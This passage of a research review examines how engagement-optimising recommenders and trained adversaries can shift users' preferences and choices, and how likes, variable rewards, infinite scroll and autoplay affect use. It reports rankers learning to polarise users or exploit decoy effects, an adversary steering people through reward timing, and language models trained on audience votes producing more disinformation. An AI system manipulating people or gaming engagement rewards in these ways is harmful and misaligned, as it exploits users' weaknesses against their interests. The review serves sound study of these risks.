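An operator could also reward an algorithm for changing users' views. For a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained one ranker that earned reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and another only for clicks on posts near the centre. The simulated users moved towards views close to their own and away from distant ones, and left if the feed bored them for too long.

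Both rankers shifted the users as intended. The polarising one began with mildly slanted posts and moved on to extreme ones once people were engaged. But it had a click rate of 59% and lost 18% of its users, compared with 60% and 15% for a ranker rewarded for any click. The ranker that drew people towards the centre had a click rate of 51% and lost 23% of its users.

The ranker rewarded for any click had the same opportunity to polarise people, but it rarely showed extreme posts and on average moved beliefs only a little. Sparr's users already readily clicked on posts that matched their views, so changing them would have brought in few extra clicks. The contrast with Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests that the outcome depends not only on reinforcement learning but also on how much more reward the ranker gets from a user it has changed.

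### More clicks on things people wanted less

Operators often treat a rise in clicks as a sign that the ranker has become better at identifying what users like. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Understanding or Manipulation*. They first showed simulated users every item on its own and recorded how likely the users were to click. Then they ran various rankers and measured how often users clicked and what share of the clicks went to the items they had favoured at the start.

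In a simulation fitted to search records, a list ordered by users' initial preferences had a click rate of 19.6%, and 84% of the clicks went to initial favourites. The ordering that drew the most clicks raised the rate to 23.2%, but the share going to favourites fell to 55%. Similarly, in a simulation fitted to records from an online game company, letting one ranking model take account of users' latest clicks raised its click rate from 45.7% to 49.5% and lowered the share going to favourites from 69% to 61%.

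Some of this exploitation needs no long-run planning. One of the simulations relied on the decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes a similar one look good. For example, a traveller might slightly prefer a fast, expensive train to a slow, cheap bus. Adding a second bus that is slower and more expensive than the first makes the traveller more likely to choose the first bus. A ranker that maximises the next click can learn to show the two buses together, because exploiting this existing weakness earns it an immediate reward.

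Zhu and colleagues count any change in preferences as manipulation if it brings the platform more clicks or sales. This definition is too broad, since it includes changes that people welcome. But their measurements do establish that an operator can't tell from a higher click rate whether people are finding more of what they came for.

### What simulated users cannot show

In each of these simulations, the researchers either specified how users could change or fitted a model that determined this. If showing a simulated user opposing views makes that user more partisan, a good learning algorithm will learn to exploit this. The result shows that the algorithm can find such a vulnerability, but doesn't show how many real people have it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-run ranker would act on its incentive, and that this may not be true in other settings.

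Simulated users also have no friends, jobs or rival apps. Real people change for many reasons at once, which may make it hard for a ranker to link this month's viewing to what it showed last month. A model fitted to real records only has data on how people behaved under past rankers, so its forecasts are least reliable for the unfamiliar feeds a new ranker might produce.

### A trained adversary against real people

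In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) began with a model of people and then tested what they learned from it on real people. In each round of their main task, a simple game, participants chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward.

The researchers trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played the game under ordinary conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" to steer this network towards choosing a target square. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could control only their timing.

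When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, although equal rewards on the two squares would suggest 50%. In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target several times at the start until the player had settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. If the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a short time. Some players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, and the adversary could exploit this by placing the other square's reward in the next round.

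In a second task, participants had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. An adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by rearranging the order of the shapes, although it received no information about the person's responses. The third task was an investment game. Participants could entrust money to a partner, the researchers tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments early on, cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalise earnings, reduced the gap between the players.

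The researchers chose each adversary's goal, so the software did not drift into manipulation by accident, but nobody programmed the tactics. The participants had little reason to care which square they chose, and people may be harder to steer when they do care.

The steering also depended on a good model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data. Against their model of human players, it succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that model. The latter succeeded 70% of the time against real people, so the model slightly overstated how easily they could be steered.

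A later paper, *Attractor Inversion* (2026), examines how this steering works. It uses networks small enough for researchers to inspect, and looks for the points where a person's leaning settles if the same outcome keeps recurring. With an adversary in the two-choice game, only the points for unrewarded choices moved significantly, which means that people's response to going unrewarded had changed but their response to rewards had not. The paper proposes using such shifts to detect reward schedules that covertly steer people. An auditor would still need a platform's records of who received which reward and when.

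The same methods can also benefit users. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), software learned from past records when to offer people different kinds of help. People were more accurate with versions trained for immediate accuracy than with help that ignored the context or a version trained only to help them learn.

### Short horizons and stubborn tastes

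One reason for scepticism is that many deployed rankers have short horizons. The fifteen predictions in X's published code all concern the user's reactions to the post being ranked, and none concerns whether the user will be easier to please later. But some companies also train rankers on long-term outcomes. Carroll and colleagues described this in 2022 as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta, though operators rarely disclose how much of a feed depends on it.

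A short horizon also protects users less than it seems to, because engineers retrain the ranker on new data, test several versions and keep the one that performs best. If they judge the versions by how many users are still active weeks later, the whole process optimises for long-term engagement even though each version optimises only one step ahead.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with problems simple enough to leave little doubt about the cause. In one, answering a question wrongly made another question easier in the next round. Ordinary short-sighted learners did not exploit this. The researchers then trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Under this selection, the learners often learned to give the wrong answer to the first question. In a simulated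 news feed, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

The invented example shows how a test between two versions (an A/B test) could lead engineers to choose a more provocative feed without intending to. Suppose two one-step rankers differ only in the weight they give to comments, and the heavier weight happens to bring provocative posts to the top. In a three-session test, the balanced version wins by 12 minutes to 9. In a ten-session test, the provocative version wins by 65 minutes to 40, and the engineers keep it without knowing why it won. This selection effect is much weaker than direct training, because engineers compare a few versions at a time while training makes millions of small adjustments. It also depends on users staying, since a test on retention will favour the balanced version if provocation drives them away.

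Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between separate environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple problems but not in the simulated feed.

A new one-step ranker can also learn exploitative methods by training on an older system's records. Zhu and colleagues trained rankers on a mix of data from a click-maximising ranker and one that respected users' initial preferences. As the click-maximiser's share of the data grew, the newly trained rankers generally got more clicks, but fewer of them were on users' favourites.

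The other main objection is that people's tastes are harder to change than the models assume. This is probably true of most people on most subjects. If a share *q* of users would change in the invented example, ten provocative sessions yield 30 + 35*q* minutes on average, so provoking everyone beats 40 minutes only if *q* is above 29%. But a ranker that personalises can provoke only the susceptible users if it can learn who they are, as the simulated one did when it left the centrist alone. Provocation can then increase total time spent even if only one user in a hundred would change. The average effect on users would be tiny, and a study that measured only the average could miss it.

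### When the software also writes the posts

A ranking algorithm can only choose among existing posts, yet Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, described sometimes scrolling on Twitter for two hours. Sohl-Dickstein was more worried about video, sound and text generated live for one person.

Researchers can test part of this with language models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each write two social media posts about each news article. Twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, each voted for one of the two posts. The researchers trained each model on its winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. A separate model checked the posts for disinformation.

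| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, votes | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, votes and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, votes | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, votes and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the second row. In one case, the trained model inflated the death toll reported in an article. Nobody had rewarded falsehood, and the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But Llama also became more popular while its disinformation fell, so competing for an audience doesn't always lead a model to produce more disinformation. Both models produced somewhat more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour, though the share stayed below 2%.

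El and Zou checked one result with real people, using sales descriptions instead of social media posts. People preferred the trained Llama's description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training had raised the rate of misrepresentation in those descriptions only from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more cases per thousand, so most of the added appeal must have come from something other than deception.

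People who want an audience can use such a model to write many versions of a post, see which does best and repeat the process. The ranker will then spread the most successful versions, even if the operator doesn't run such a model itself.

Posts written by a language model would also weaken the protection of a short horizon. In the invented example, the one-step ranker never chose provocative posts because they held people for 3 minutes at first, while balanced ones held them for 4. If a model could write a provocative post that held people for 4.1 minutes from the start, the one-step ranker would choose it every time. Three sessions later the user would have changed, although the ranker's training had never rewarded long-run effects.

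## Do unpredictable rewards keep people scrolling and posting?

People who compare feeds to slot machines are making two claims. The first is that likes and good posts act as rewards, so people post or scroll more when they get more of them. The second is that people keep going longer for unpredictable rewards than for predictable ones of the same size. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least for posting. Studies of animals and shoppers support the second, but apparently nobody has tested it on a feed.

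### Four rules for handing out rewards

In psychology, a schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which actions earn a reward. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described how animals, mostly pigeons pecking at a disc for grain, behaved under many such rules. Rewards depend on the number of actions in ratio schedules and on the time elapsed in interval schedules, and either kind can be fixed or variable.

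| Schedule | What earns a reward | Everyday example | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth action | A café card with every tenth coffee free | Fast work with a pause after each reward; stops soon after rewards end |
| Variable ratio | An action after an unpredictable number of others | A slot machine | The fastest work, with little pausing; slow to stop |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | Checking for post that comes at noon | Little at first, then more as the time approaches |
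| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | Checking for a reply to a letter | Slow, steady work; slow to stop |

On an interval schedule, extra effort brings little more food. If grain becomes available about once a minute, a pigeon that pecks every second gets hardly more than one that pecks every ten seconds. On a ratio schedule, pecking twice as fast gets a pigeon twice as much grain, which helps explain why animals work faster on ratio schedules.

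Animals often prefer variable reward schedules to fixed ones. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons could earn food at the same average rate from a fixed-interval or a variable-interval schedule. They got about 90% of their food from the variable one. In a 1970 experiment, however, pigeons shifted towards the fixed schedule when the wait for food grew longer.

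A preference for variable rewards can arise without a taste for surprise, if quick rewards count for much more than slow ones. Suppose a pigeon values food after a delay of *d* seconds at 1/(1 + 0.1*d*). Food after a fixed wait of 30 seconds is then worth 0.25. An even chance of waiting 5 or 55 seconds also averages 30 seconds, but is worth 0.41, because the quick reward more than makes up for the slow one. Similarly, a feed in which good posts turn up at random will sometimes offer one on the first swipe.

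### Why a dry spell doesn't stop people

If each swipe has a 0.2 chance of bringing up a post worth seeing, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Someone who swipes 200 times can expect about four runs of ten or more misses, so ten dull posts in a row are weak evidence that the feed has got worse. If a good post came on exactly every fifth swipe, the user would know that something had changed as soon as a fifth swipe brought up a dull one.

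How long it makes sense to keep scrolling depends on what the user expected. A user who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the feed has no good posts left should raise that estimate to about 9% after ten dull posts in a row, 47% after twenty and 89% after thirty. A reasonable person might therefore swipe past twenty dull posts before giving up.

Strictly speaking, this is a random-ratio schedule, because each swipe has the same chance of success whatever came before. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* treats it as close to a variable-ratio schedule and notes that both lead to frequent gambling that is hard to suppress. It also cites a study in which frequent gamblers kept responding for longer than others after the rewards ended. This may be because gambling had made them persistent or because persistent people gamble more.

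Feeds almost never run out of good posts, so this reasoning applies more to when people end a session than to whether they delete the app. A run of dull posts could prompt people to put the phone down, but the prompt is weak when good posts arrive irregularly, because the next good one may be a swipe away.

### What dopamine does and doesn't explain

Theories of learning describe the effect of surprise with the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. After each outcome, the learner adjusts its expectation by a fraction of the error:

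new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Suppose a good post is worth 1, a dull one is worth 0, and a user expects 0.2 from each swipe. A good post produces an error of +0.8 and a dull one an error of −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises to 0.28 after the good post or falls to 0.18 after the dull one. If every post were good, the expectation would climb to 1 and the errors would disappear. If one post in five is good, the errors continue, although they average zero.

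Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *Science* in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal errors of this kind. The cells fired more when a reward was better than expected and less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and a fully predicted reward left their firing unchanged. The gambling research centre at the University of British Columbia points to a 2003 study in which the dopamine response was greatest when the chance of reward was 50%. It was also greatest when the reward's size varied most.

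People often cite these findings to explain the pull of social media. Burr and colleagues quote Facebook's former president, Sean Parker, who said its makers wanted to give users "a little dopamine hit every once in a while". Parker was talking about likes and comments, which he said were meant to get people to post more.

Prediction errors are a poor sign of manipulation, though, because they are part of ordinary learning, and conversations and novels produce them too. *Digital Being* argues that platforms deliberately exploit the anticipation of reward, but accepts that socialising offline is also unpredictable. Its case therefore relies on how much novelty a phone supplies and how quickly.

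A dopamine response also doesn't mean that people are enjoying themselves. Gunschera (2026) describes a leading theory of addiction in which wanting something and liking it are separate processes. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, a study of young adults, fits this distinction. How much participants said they wanted to use social media helped explain how often they checked it, even after the researchers accounted for how much they said they liked it. But the influence could run the other way, since people who notice that they check constantly may conclude that they want to.

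The most direct brain evidence on likes is thin. In *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026), a review of research on status and the brain, it consists of a single study of adolescents using a simulated Instagram. Photos with many likes produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, than photos with few. The scans measured blood flow rather than dopamine, and the study did not compare predictable likes with unpredictable ones.

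### Which schedule does a feed resemble?

Popular accounts often group social media likes with slot machines as "variable ratio" rewards, as Insight Decode's *(Behavioural Science) #35 Variable Reward Schedules* (2026) does. Waiting for likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because likes arrive as other people come across a post, and opening the app more often doesn't make them arrive any faster. Animals on such a schedule check at a steady, moderate pace.

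Swiping is more like playing a slot machine, because each swipe may bring a reward and faster swiping brings more of them. But a slot machine's odds stay the same throughout a session, whereas a feed that sorts posts by score shows the most promising ones first. The chance of a good post should therefore fall as the user scrolls, unless new posts keep arriving.

Engineers also have a reason to make feeds less like slot machines. If each post is either good or dull, the spread of outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a good one. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the spread from 0.16 to 0.25, but raising it to 0.9 reduces the spread to 0.09. A perfect ranker would make every post a good one, and animals rewarded every time tend to stop soon after the rewards end. If unpredictability were the main attraction, people should begin to lose interest once more than half the posts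 were good. Some unpredictability would remain even then, because good posts vary in quality.

An operator could still hold back good posts and release them at irregular intervals. Niazi found no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and says that showing they do would require design evidence that platforms have not made public. Niazi is a pharmaceutical scientist and the review's only author, but nothing in X's published code contradicts this finding, and none of the re-ordering rules that Antipov lists holds back good posts for later.

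A feed can be unpredictable without anyone planning it. If a ranker always shows the posts it predicts the user will like most, but only one prediction in five is right, the user sees the same mixture of good and dull posts as if someone had set the odds at one in five. To distinguish imperfect prediction from deliberate rationing, an auditor would need to see the posts that the ranker passed over. If it repeatedly skipped a high-scoring post, showed several weaker ones and then brought the first one back, that would suggest rationing.

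Some people in the industry have openly drawn on Skinner's work. Kozyreva and colleagues report that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that reinforcement schedules had inspired its algorithms. The design writer Nir Eyal recommended variable rewards to developers in *Want to hook your users drive them crazy*, a post on the blog Nir and Far. His examples included Pinterest's endless supply of pictures and the list of popular articles beside the post itself. These statements show that designers knew the theory and wanted to use it, but a list of popular articles is very different from a calibrated reinforcement schedule.

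Software might also end up giving irregular rewards simply by maximising the time people spend on it. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) is a mathematical model of a person who reads in order to make a decision and stops when reading no longer seems worthwhile. The platform chooses what information to provide so as to keep the person reading as long as possible. Under the optimal policy, the reader continues at almost every moment only because the next item might change their mind about what to do, and their beliefs can't shift gradually. Someone choosing between two phones, for example, would keep reading for one review that could settle the choice, but not for a series of reviews that each made a negligible difference.

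In the paper, such jumps represent sensational news stories, which change a reader's beliefs either a lot or not at all. The result depends on the assumption that readers understand what the platform is doing and read only to make a decision, but few people scroll for that reason. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained is closer to real behaviour, because it steered people using only the timing of rewards. But it influenced which square they chose, not how long they played.

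People say that surprise is part of a feed's appeal. Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025) describes a survey in which users rated TikTok above Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts for pleasant surprises, accurate recommendations and ease of use. Since TikTok led on all three, the ratings can't show which of them keeps people watching. Meredith David, one of the researchers, considered ease of use the prerequisite for the other two.

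### What likes do to people who post

The evidence on likes is much better, mainly because posts and their likes are public. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared each user to an animal that can press a lever for a reward whenever it wants, with posting as the lever press and likes as the reward.

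Their model weighs two costs. Posting again soon takes effort, since people need to find and upload another picture. Waiting also has a cost, because the user misses the likes that another post would have earned. When likes are plentiful, waiting costs more, so people should post sooner. In a simple version of this theory, the effort cost is *C*/*t* and the cost of waiting is *Rt*, where *t* is the gap between posts and *R* is the average rate of reward. The total is smallest when

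*t* = √(*C*/*R*)

Quadrupling the average reward would therefore halve the best gap. In the full model, users learn the average reward from their prediction errors and adjust their pace as they go.

On Instagram, gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the model's estimate of a user's reward rate was high. On the forums, they were 8% shorter for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. The learning model explained the timing of posts better than one that assumed a constant pace for about 70% of Instagram users. It also did better than a model based on how animals forage. But when the researchers grouped users by how they learned, one group barely responded to likes.

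Records like these can't fully separate the effect of likes from other causes. Someone on holiday may take better pictures, get more likes and post more often, without the likes causing the extra posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes and receive likes that appeared to come from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

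This is evidence of cause and effect, but participants posted about once every two minutes, whereas the Instagram figures imply a typical gap of nearly two days. A later study, *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, used a similar meme experiment lasting 14 minutes and again compared high with low numbers of likes.

On Reddit, people also posted more after encouragement. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, compared users who had received positive feedback with similar users who hadn't, across 11 million posts. Those who had received feedback then posted about 2% more often per day, and their posts earned higher scores. Matching similar users can't rule out every difference between the groups, but the small effect is consistent with the results of a much larger experiment on Twitter.

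### Turning up the attention for 1.6 million people

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a field experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter randomly chose a third of them and multiplied their posts' ranking scores by 16 for two weeks. The boosted users didn't know about the change and saw only the likes, replies and retweets that followed.

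On average, boosted users received 724 such reactions during the experiment, compared with 269 for everyone else. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to relatively few people.

The researchers measured the effects over the next two weeks, after the boost had ended.

| Activity over two weeks | Without the boost | Change after the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589 | +6.0 (1.0%) |
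| Tweets written | 38.3 | +0.7 (1.7%) |
| Likes given to others | 145.3 | +2.4 (1.7%) |

Because Twitter assigned the boost at random, these differences are the best evidence that attention from others makes people use a platform more. The effect outlasted the extra attention. Boosted users may also have gained followers. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no sign that this distorted their results, but couldn't rule it out.

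The estimated effect of one extra reaction depends on the method of averaging. Dividing the six extra minutes by the 456 extra reactions gives less than a second per reaction. The researchers also used machine learning to estimate the effect of a reaction on each user, based on past activity and other details, and these estimates averaged 8.4 seconds. The tenfold difference probably arises because most of the extra reactions went to popular users, who cared little about each one.

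Most users hardly responded, and for more than a quarter the estimated effect was negative. In the most responsive 1%, one extra reaction added an average of 2.4 minutes over two weeks. These users tended to have older accounts and follow more people, but use Twitter less regularly. The true figure for this group may be lower, because the highest of several million uncertain estimates tend to be overestimates.

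An operator could use such estimates to decide who gets attention. Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest a ranking formula that does this:

score = predicted engagement by the reader × (1 + λ × the author's expected response)

Here λ sets how much the author's response counts. If λ is 0.5 and the response is in minutes, the formula multiplies the score of a post from someone in the top 1% by about 2.2, and the score of a typical post from anyone else by about 1.06. Readers would then see some posts partly because their authors are easy to draw back in. Many authors would welcome the attention, but they wouldn't know that the software had selected them because they are susceptible to it.

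Twitter was already doing something similar. Mummalaneni and colleagues mention that one of its approaches at the time was to arrange extra engagement for people who used the site little. This is better evidence that an operator managed social rewards than any remark about dopamine. But it concerns how much reward people got and who got it, and is not evidence that Twitter made rewards unpredictable.

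### Stronger effects in people with depression

Small average effects may hide larger ones in vulnerable groups. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (July 2026), Mirea, Chen and colleagues looked at 17 million tweets by 7,736 people. They tested whether users posted more the day after their posts earned more likes, and whether this link was stronger in people with depression.

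They measured depression differently in each of three groups of users. In the first, they compared people who had mentioned a diagnosis on Twitter with randomly chosen users. The second group answered one question about how often they had recently felt depressed, and the third completed a standard questionnaire. The table gives standardised coefficients, which express the link on a common scale and allow for how much each person had posted the day before.

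| Group | Users | Link between likes and next-day posting | How much stronger the link was with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a diagnosis, or chosen at random | 6,046 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Recruited through Twitter advertisements | 601 | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.026 |
| Recruited through a crowdsourcing site | 1,089 | −0.017 | 0.008 |

The link was stronger among more depressed people in all three groups, and the researchers had registered their plan for the third analysis in advance. But the effects were small, and some depended on the measure used. In the second group, the result held when the researchers divided people into high and low depression, but not when they used the full five-point scale. They also found no consistent pattern for retweets.

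In the third group, people on average posted less after a day with more likes, the opposite of what reward learning predicts. Mirea and colleagues suggest this may be because likes did less to encourage posting among people who generally received few of them. People might also feel satisfied after a popular post and take a day off, which would appear as a negative effect when one day is compared with the next.

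This explanation seems to conflict with Lindström and colleagues' finding that likes had less effect on people with many followers. Both could be true, because Mirea and colleagues counted likes on a logarithmic scale, where going from 100 likes to 1,000 is about as large a change as going from 10 to 100. A popular user could therefore care less about each like and still respond more to a tenfold increase.

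The study also doesn't show whether depression makes people more responsive to approval or whether people who depend on approval become depressed when it doesn't come. Mirea and colleagues also cite research in which adolescents learned faster from likes and habitual users responded less to them. Likes may therefore matter more while someone is forming a habit than after it is established.

### The experiment still to be done

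All of these studies concern rewards for posting. Mummalaneni and colleagues also measured total time on Twitter, which includes scrolling, but they changed only the reaction to people's own posts. None of the studies varied how often users came across a good post while scrolling, and most people scroll far more than they post.

Lindström and colleagues' experiment also tested the amount of reward, not its unpredictability. It changed the average number of likes between its two halves but kept the spread the same, with ten equally likely values in each half. A test of unpredictability would do nearly the opposite. Relative to the average, likes were about three times as unpredictable in the half where they were scarce, and people posted more slowly in that half. This isn't evidence against an effect of unpredictability, because the lower average could easily have outweighed it.

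A fair test would keep the average reward rate the same and change only the predictability, as animal researchers routinely do. In *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation*, three groups of mice pressed a lever for rewards that became available once a minute on average. For one group, a reward was certain to become available every 60 seconds. Another group had a 50% chance every 30 seconds, and the third had a 10% chance every 6 seconds.

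*Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* draws on other animal experiments to argue that uncertain rewards support addictive use. In one, animals that had earned rewards on a variable ratio later took more risks in their decisions than those that had earned them on a fixed ratio. In another, animals given amphetamine on a variable ratio later sought the drug more. These results are reasons to test the idea on people, but drugs given to caged animals are a poor substitute for the posts people see on social media.

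The closest human evidence comes from shopping. In *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty*, Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018) ran four experiments in which people received an incentive, such as a discount, and could repeat the behaviour that earned it. They repeated it more often when the incentive was uncertain, even when the certain incentive was worth more than the uncertain one was on average.

Shen and colleagues found the effect only when people learned the outcome immediately, and only after they had begun repeating the action. They concluded that learning the outcome is itself rewarding. If the same is true of feeds, unpredictability should matter more for swiping, where the next post appears at once, than for posting, where likes arrive over minutes or hours. It should also do more to prolong a session than to make someone open the app.

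No published experiment seems to have tested this with a feed or with likes, though one would be simple to run. Researchers could ask one group of people to rate some posts, then show those posts to two other groups in different orders. One group would see a good post on every fifth swipe, and the other would see just as many good posts at random. Later, both feeds would switch to only dull posts, and the researchers would measure how long people kept scrolling. To test likes, they could give one group exactly ten per post and the other between 0 and 20, averaging ten.

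If people kept swiping longer on the irregular feed, an operator could prolong sessions just by reordering posts. If both groups stopped at about the same time, the average quality of the posts and the ease of swiping would be more likely explanations for long sessions. An operator could run this test on its own users, as Twitter did with the boost.

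## What have feeds taken from games and gambling machines, and does it work?

Feeds have taken less from games and gambling machines than critics suggest, and some of their most criticised features came from elsewhere. Infinite scroll, for example, began in image search. The best evidence of whether a feature works comes from experiments that switch it off and measure what people then do, but researchers have done this for only a few features.

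| Technique | Origin | Form in a feed | Evidence that it adds time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Slot machines | No clear equivalent | Doubtful even in gambling |
| Infinite scroll | Image search | Posts load without end | Alleged, not measured |
| Autoplay | Video services | The next video starts by itself | One small experiment on Netflix |
| Notifications | Email | Alerts that bring people back | Mixed, and may reverse over a year |
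| Streaks | Games | A count of consecutive days | They bring people back, but nobody has counted the minutes |
| Pull-to-refresh | Phone apps | A downward swipe loads new posts | Alleged, not measured |
| Like counts | Social media | A number under each post | No published effect on time |
| Loot boxes | Games | No clear equivalent | Studies measure spending, not time |
| Matchmaking that prevents quitting | Games | Timing good posts to stop people leaving | Simulation only |

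### Near misses

A near miss on a slot machine is a losing spin that looks almost like a win, such as cherry, cherry, lemon. Unlike a near miss in basketball, which helps the player aim the next shot, it doesn't help predict the next spin. B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep gamblers playing anyway, because people have learned to associate cherries with winning.

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found that the evidence that near misses keep people gambling is weaker than its reputation. In one of the most cited experiments, people played a simulated machine with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, and then the wins stopped. After that, the 30% group played about ten more spins on average, and the others six or seven. But the near misses stopped along with the wins, so they can't have been rewarding those extra spins, and a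 few very persistent players could have raised the average. In another well-known experiment, a near miss came before every win, so seeing one meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, a clue that real machines don't offer. Several attempts to repeat the classic results failed or succeeded only in part.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. People paid 5 cents a play, and one play in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays the wins stopped, and some people saw near misses instead while others saw losses that looked less like wins. Among the 178 people who played on, the type of loss made no significant difference to how long they continued. Two versions of the test with eight pigeons each were equally inconclusive.

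These tests may have missed a real effect, because in a further experiment pigeons clearly learned that a signal meant food, but even that signal didn't keep them pecking once the food stopped. There is better evidence that near misses affect feelings. *Gambling and virtual reality* (2024) cites brain scans in which near misses activated some of the same reward circuits as wins, and studies in which gamblers said they felt more motivated to continue after near misses. It remains uncertain whether they then gamble for longer, although *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) still presents the 30% result as established.

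Even if near misses keep people gambling in casinos, it is hard to say what would count as one in a feed. A dull post doesn't look like one that was almost good. Someone who hoped for 100 likes and got 98 has had something closer to a near miss, but the number of likes depends on other people.

Slot machines also present some losses as wins. A gambler who bets one credit on each of 20 lines and gets 8 credits back has lost 12, but the machine still plays its winning lights and sounds. A rough equivalent in feeds is an alert that looks like news from a friend but turns out to be a suggestion to follow a stranger. No published experiment seems to have measured whether such alerts make people stay longer.

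### Play without interruption

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Some gamblers told her they played less to win than to stay in "the machine zone", a state in which time and worries fall away. Designers had made this state easier to reach by replacing levers with buttons and coins with credit, which left fewer pauses. On this account, smooth play is part of the attraction, whatever the schedule of rewards. Interviews are good evidence of what gamblers feel, but not of how much longer these design changes keep them playing.

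Infinite scroll removes pauses too, but its inventors had other reasons for creating it. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02*, three developers working on Microsoft's MSN image search noticed in 2005 that people kept clicking through to the next page of results, so they made the results load continuously. The designer Aza Raskin had the same idea in 2006, arguing that a "next page" link shifts people's attention from what they are reading to how to get more. In 2008 a free plugin brought the technique to ordinary websites, and its developer promised that it would retain users "far better". By 2019 Raskin regretted the invention, saying that ease of use isn't always best for the user.

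The plugin's promise was a sales pitch, and later experiments haven't tested it. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), some of the 30 participants used an ordinary infinite feed and others had to react to posts as they went. Those who had to react remembered more of what they had seen but took longer to get through it, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped sooner. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) and *Can't Stop* (2026) left infinite scroll in place and interrupted people after 15 minutes. The earlier study used a pop-up like those on TikTok and Instagram, and the later one also tried interference that built up over three and a half minutes, such as spots covering the screen. Both recorded how long people took to stop after the interruption. To measure the effect of infinite scroll, researchers would have to compare it with a feed that has pages.

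### Turning autoplay off

The best experiment on a single feature concerns Netflix, which by default starts the next episode after five seconds. For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers recruited 76 regular viewers in the United States and told a randomly chosen half to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months, when participants had watched for about 50 minutes a day.

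Both groups watched more than before, perhaps because the study kept Netflix on their minds, but the daily viewing of the group without autoplay rose by 21 minutes less than the other group's. Compared with the other group, its sessions were also 17.6 minutes shorter, and it took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't change significantly. Brennan Schaffner, the study's lead author, told UChicago News that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to reconsider why they opened Netflix, and the results fit that explanation.

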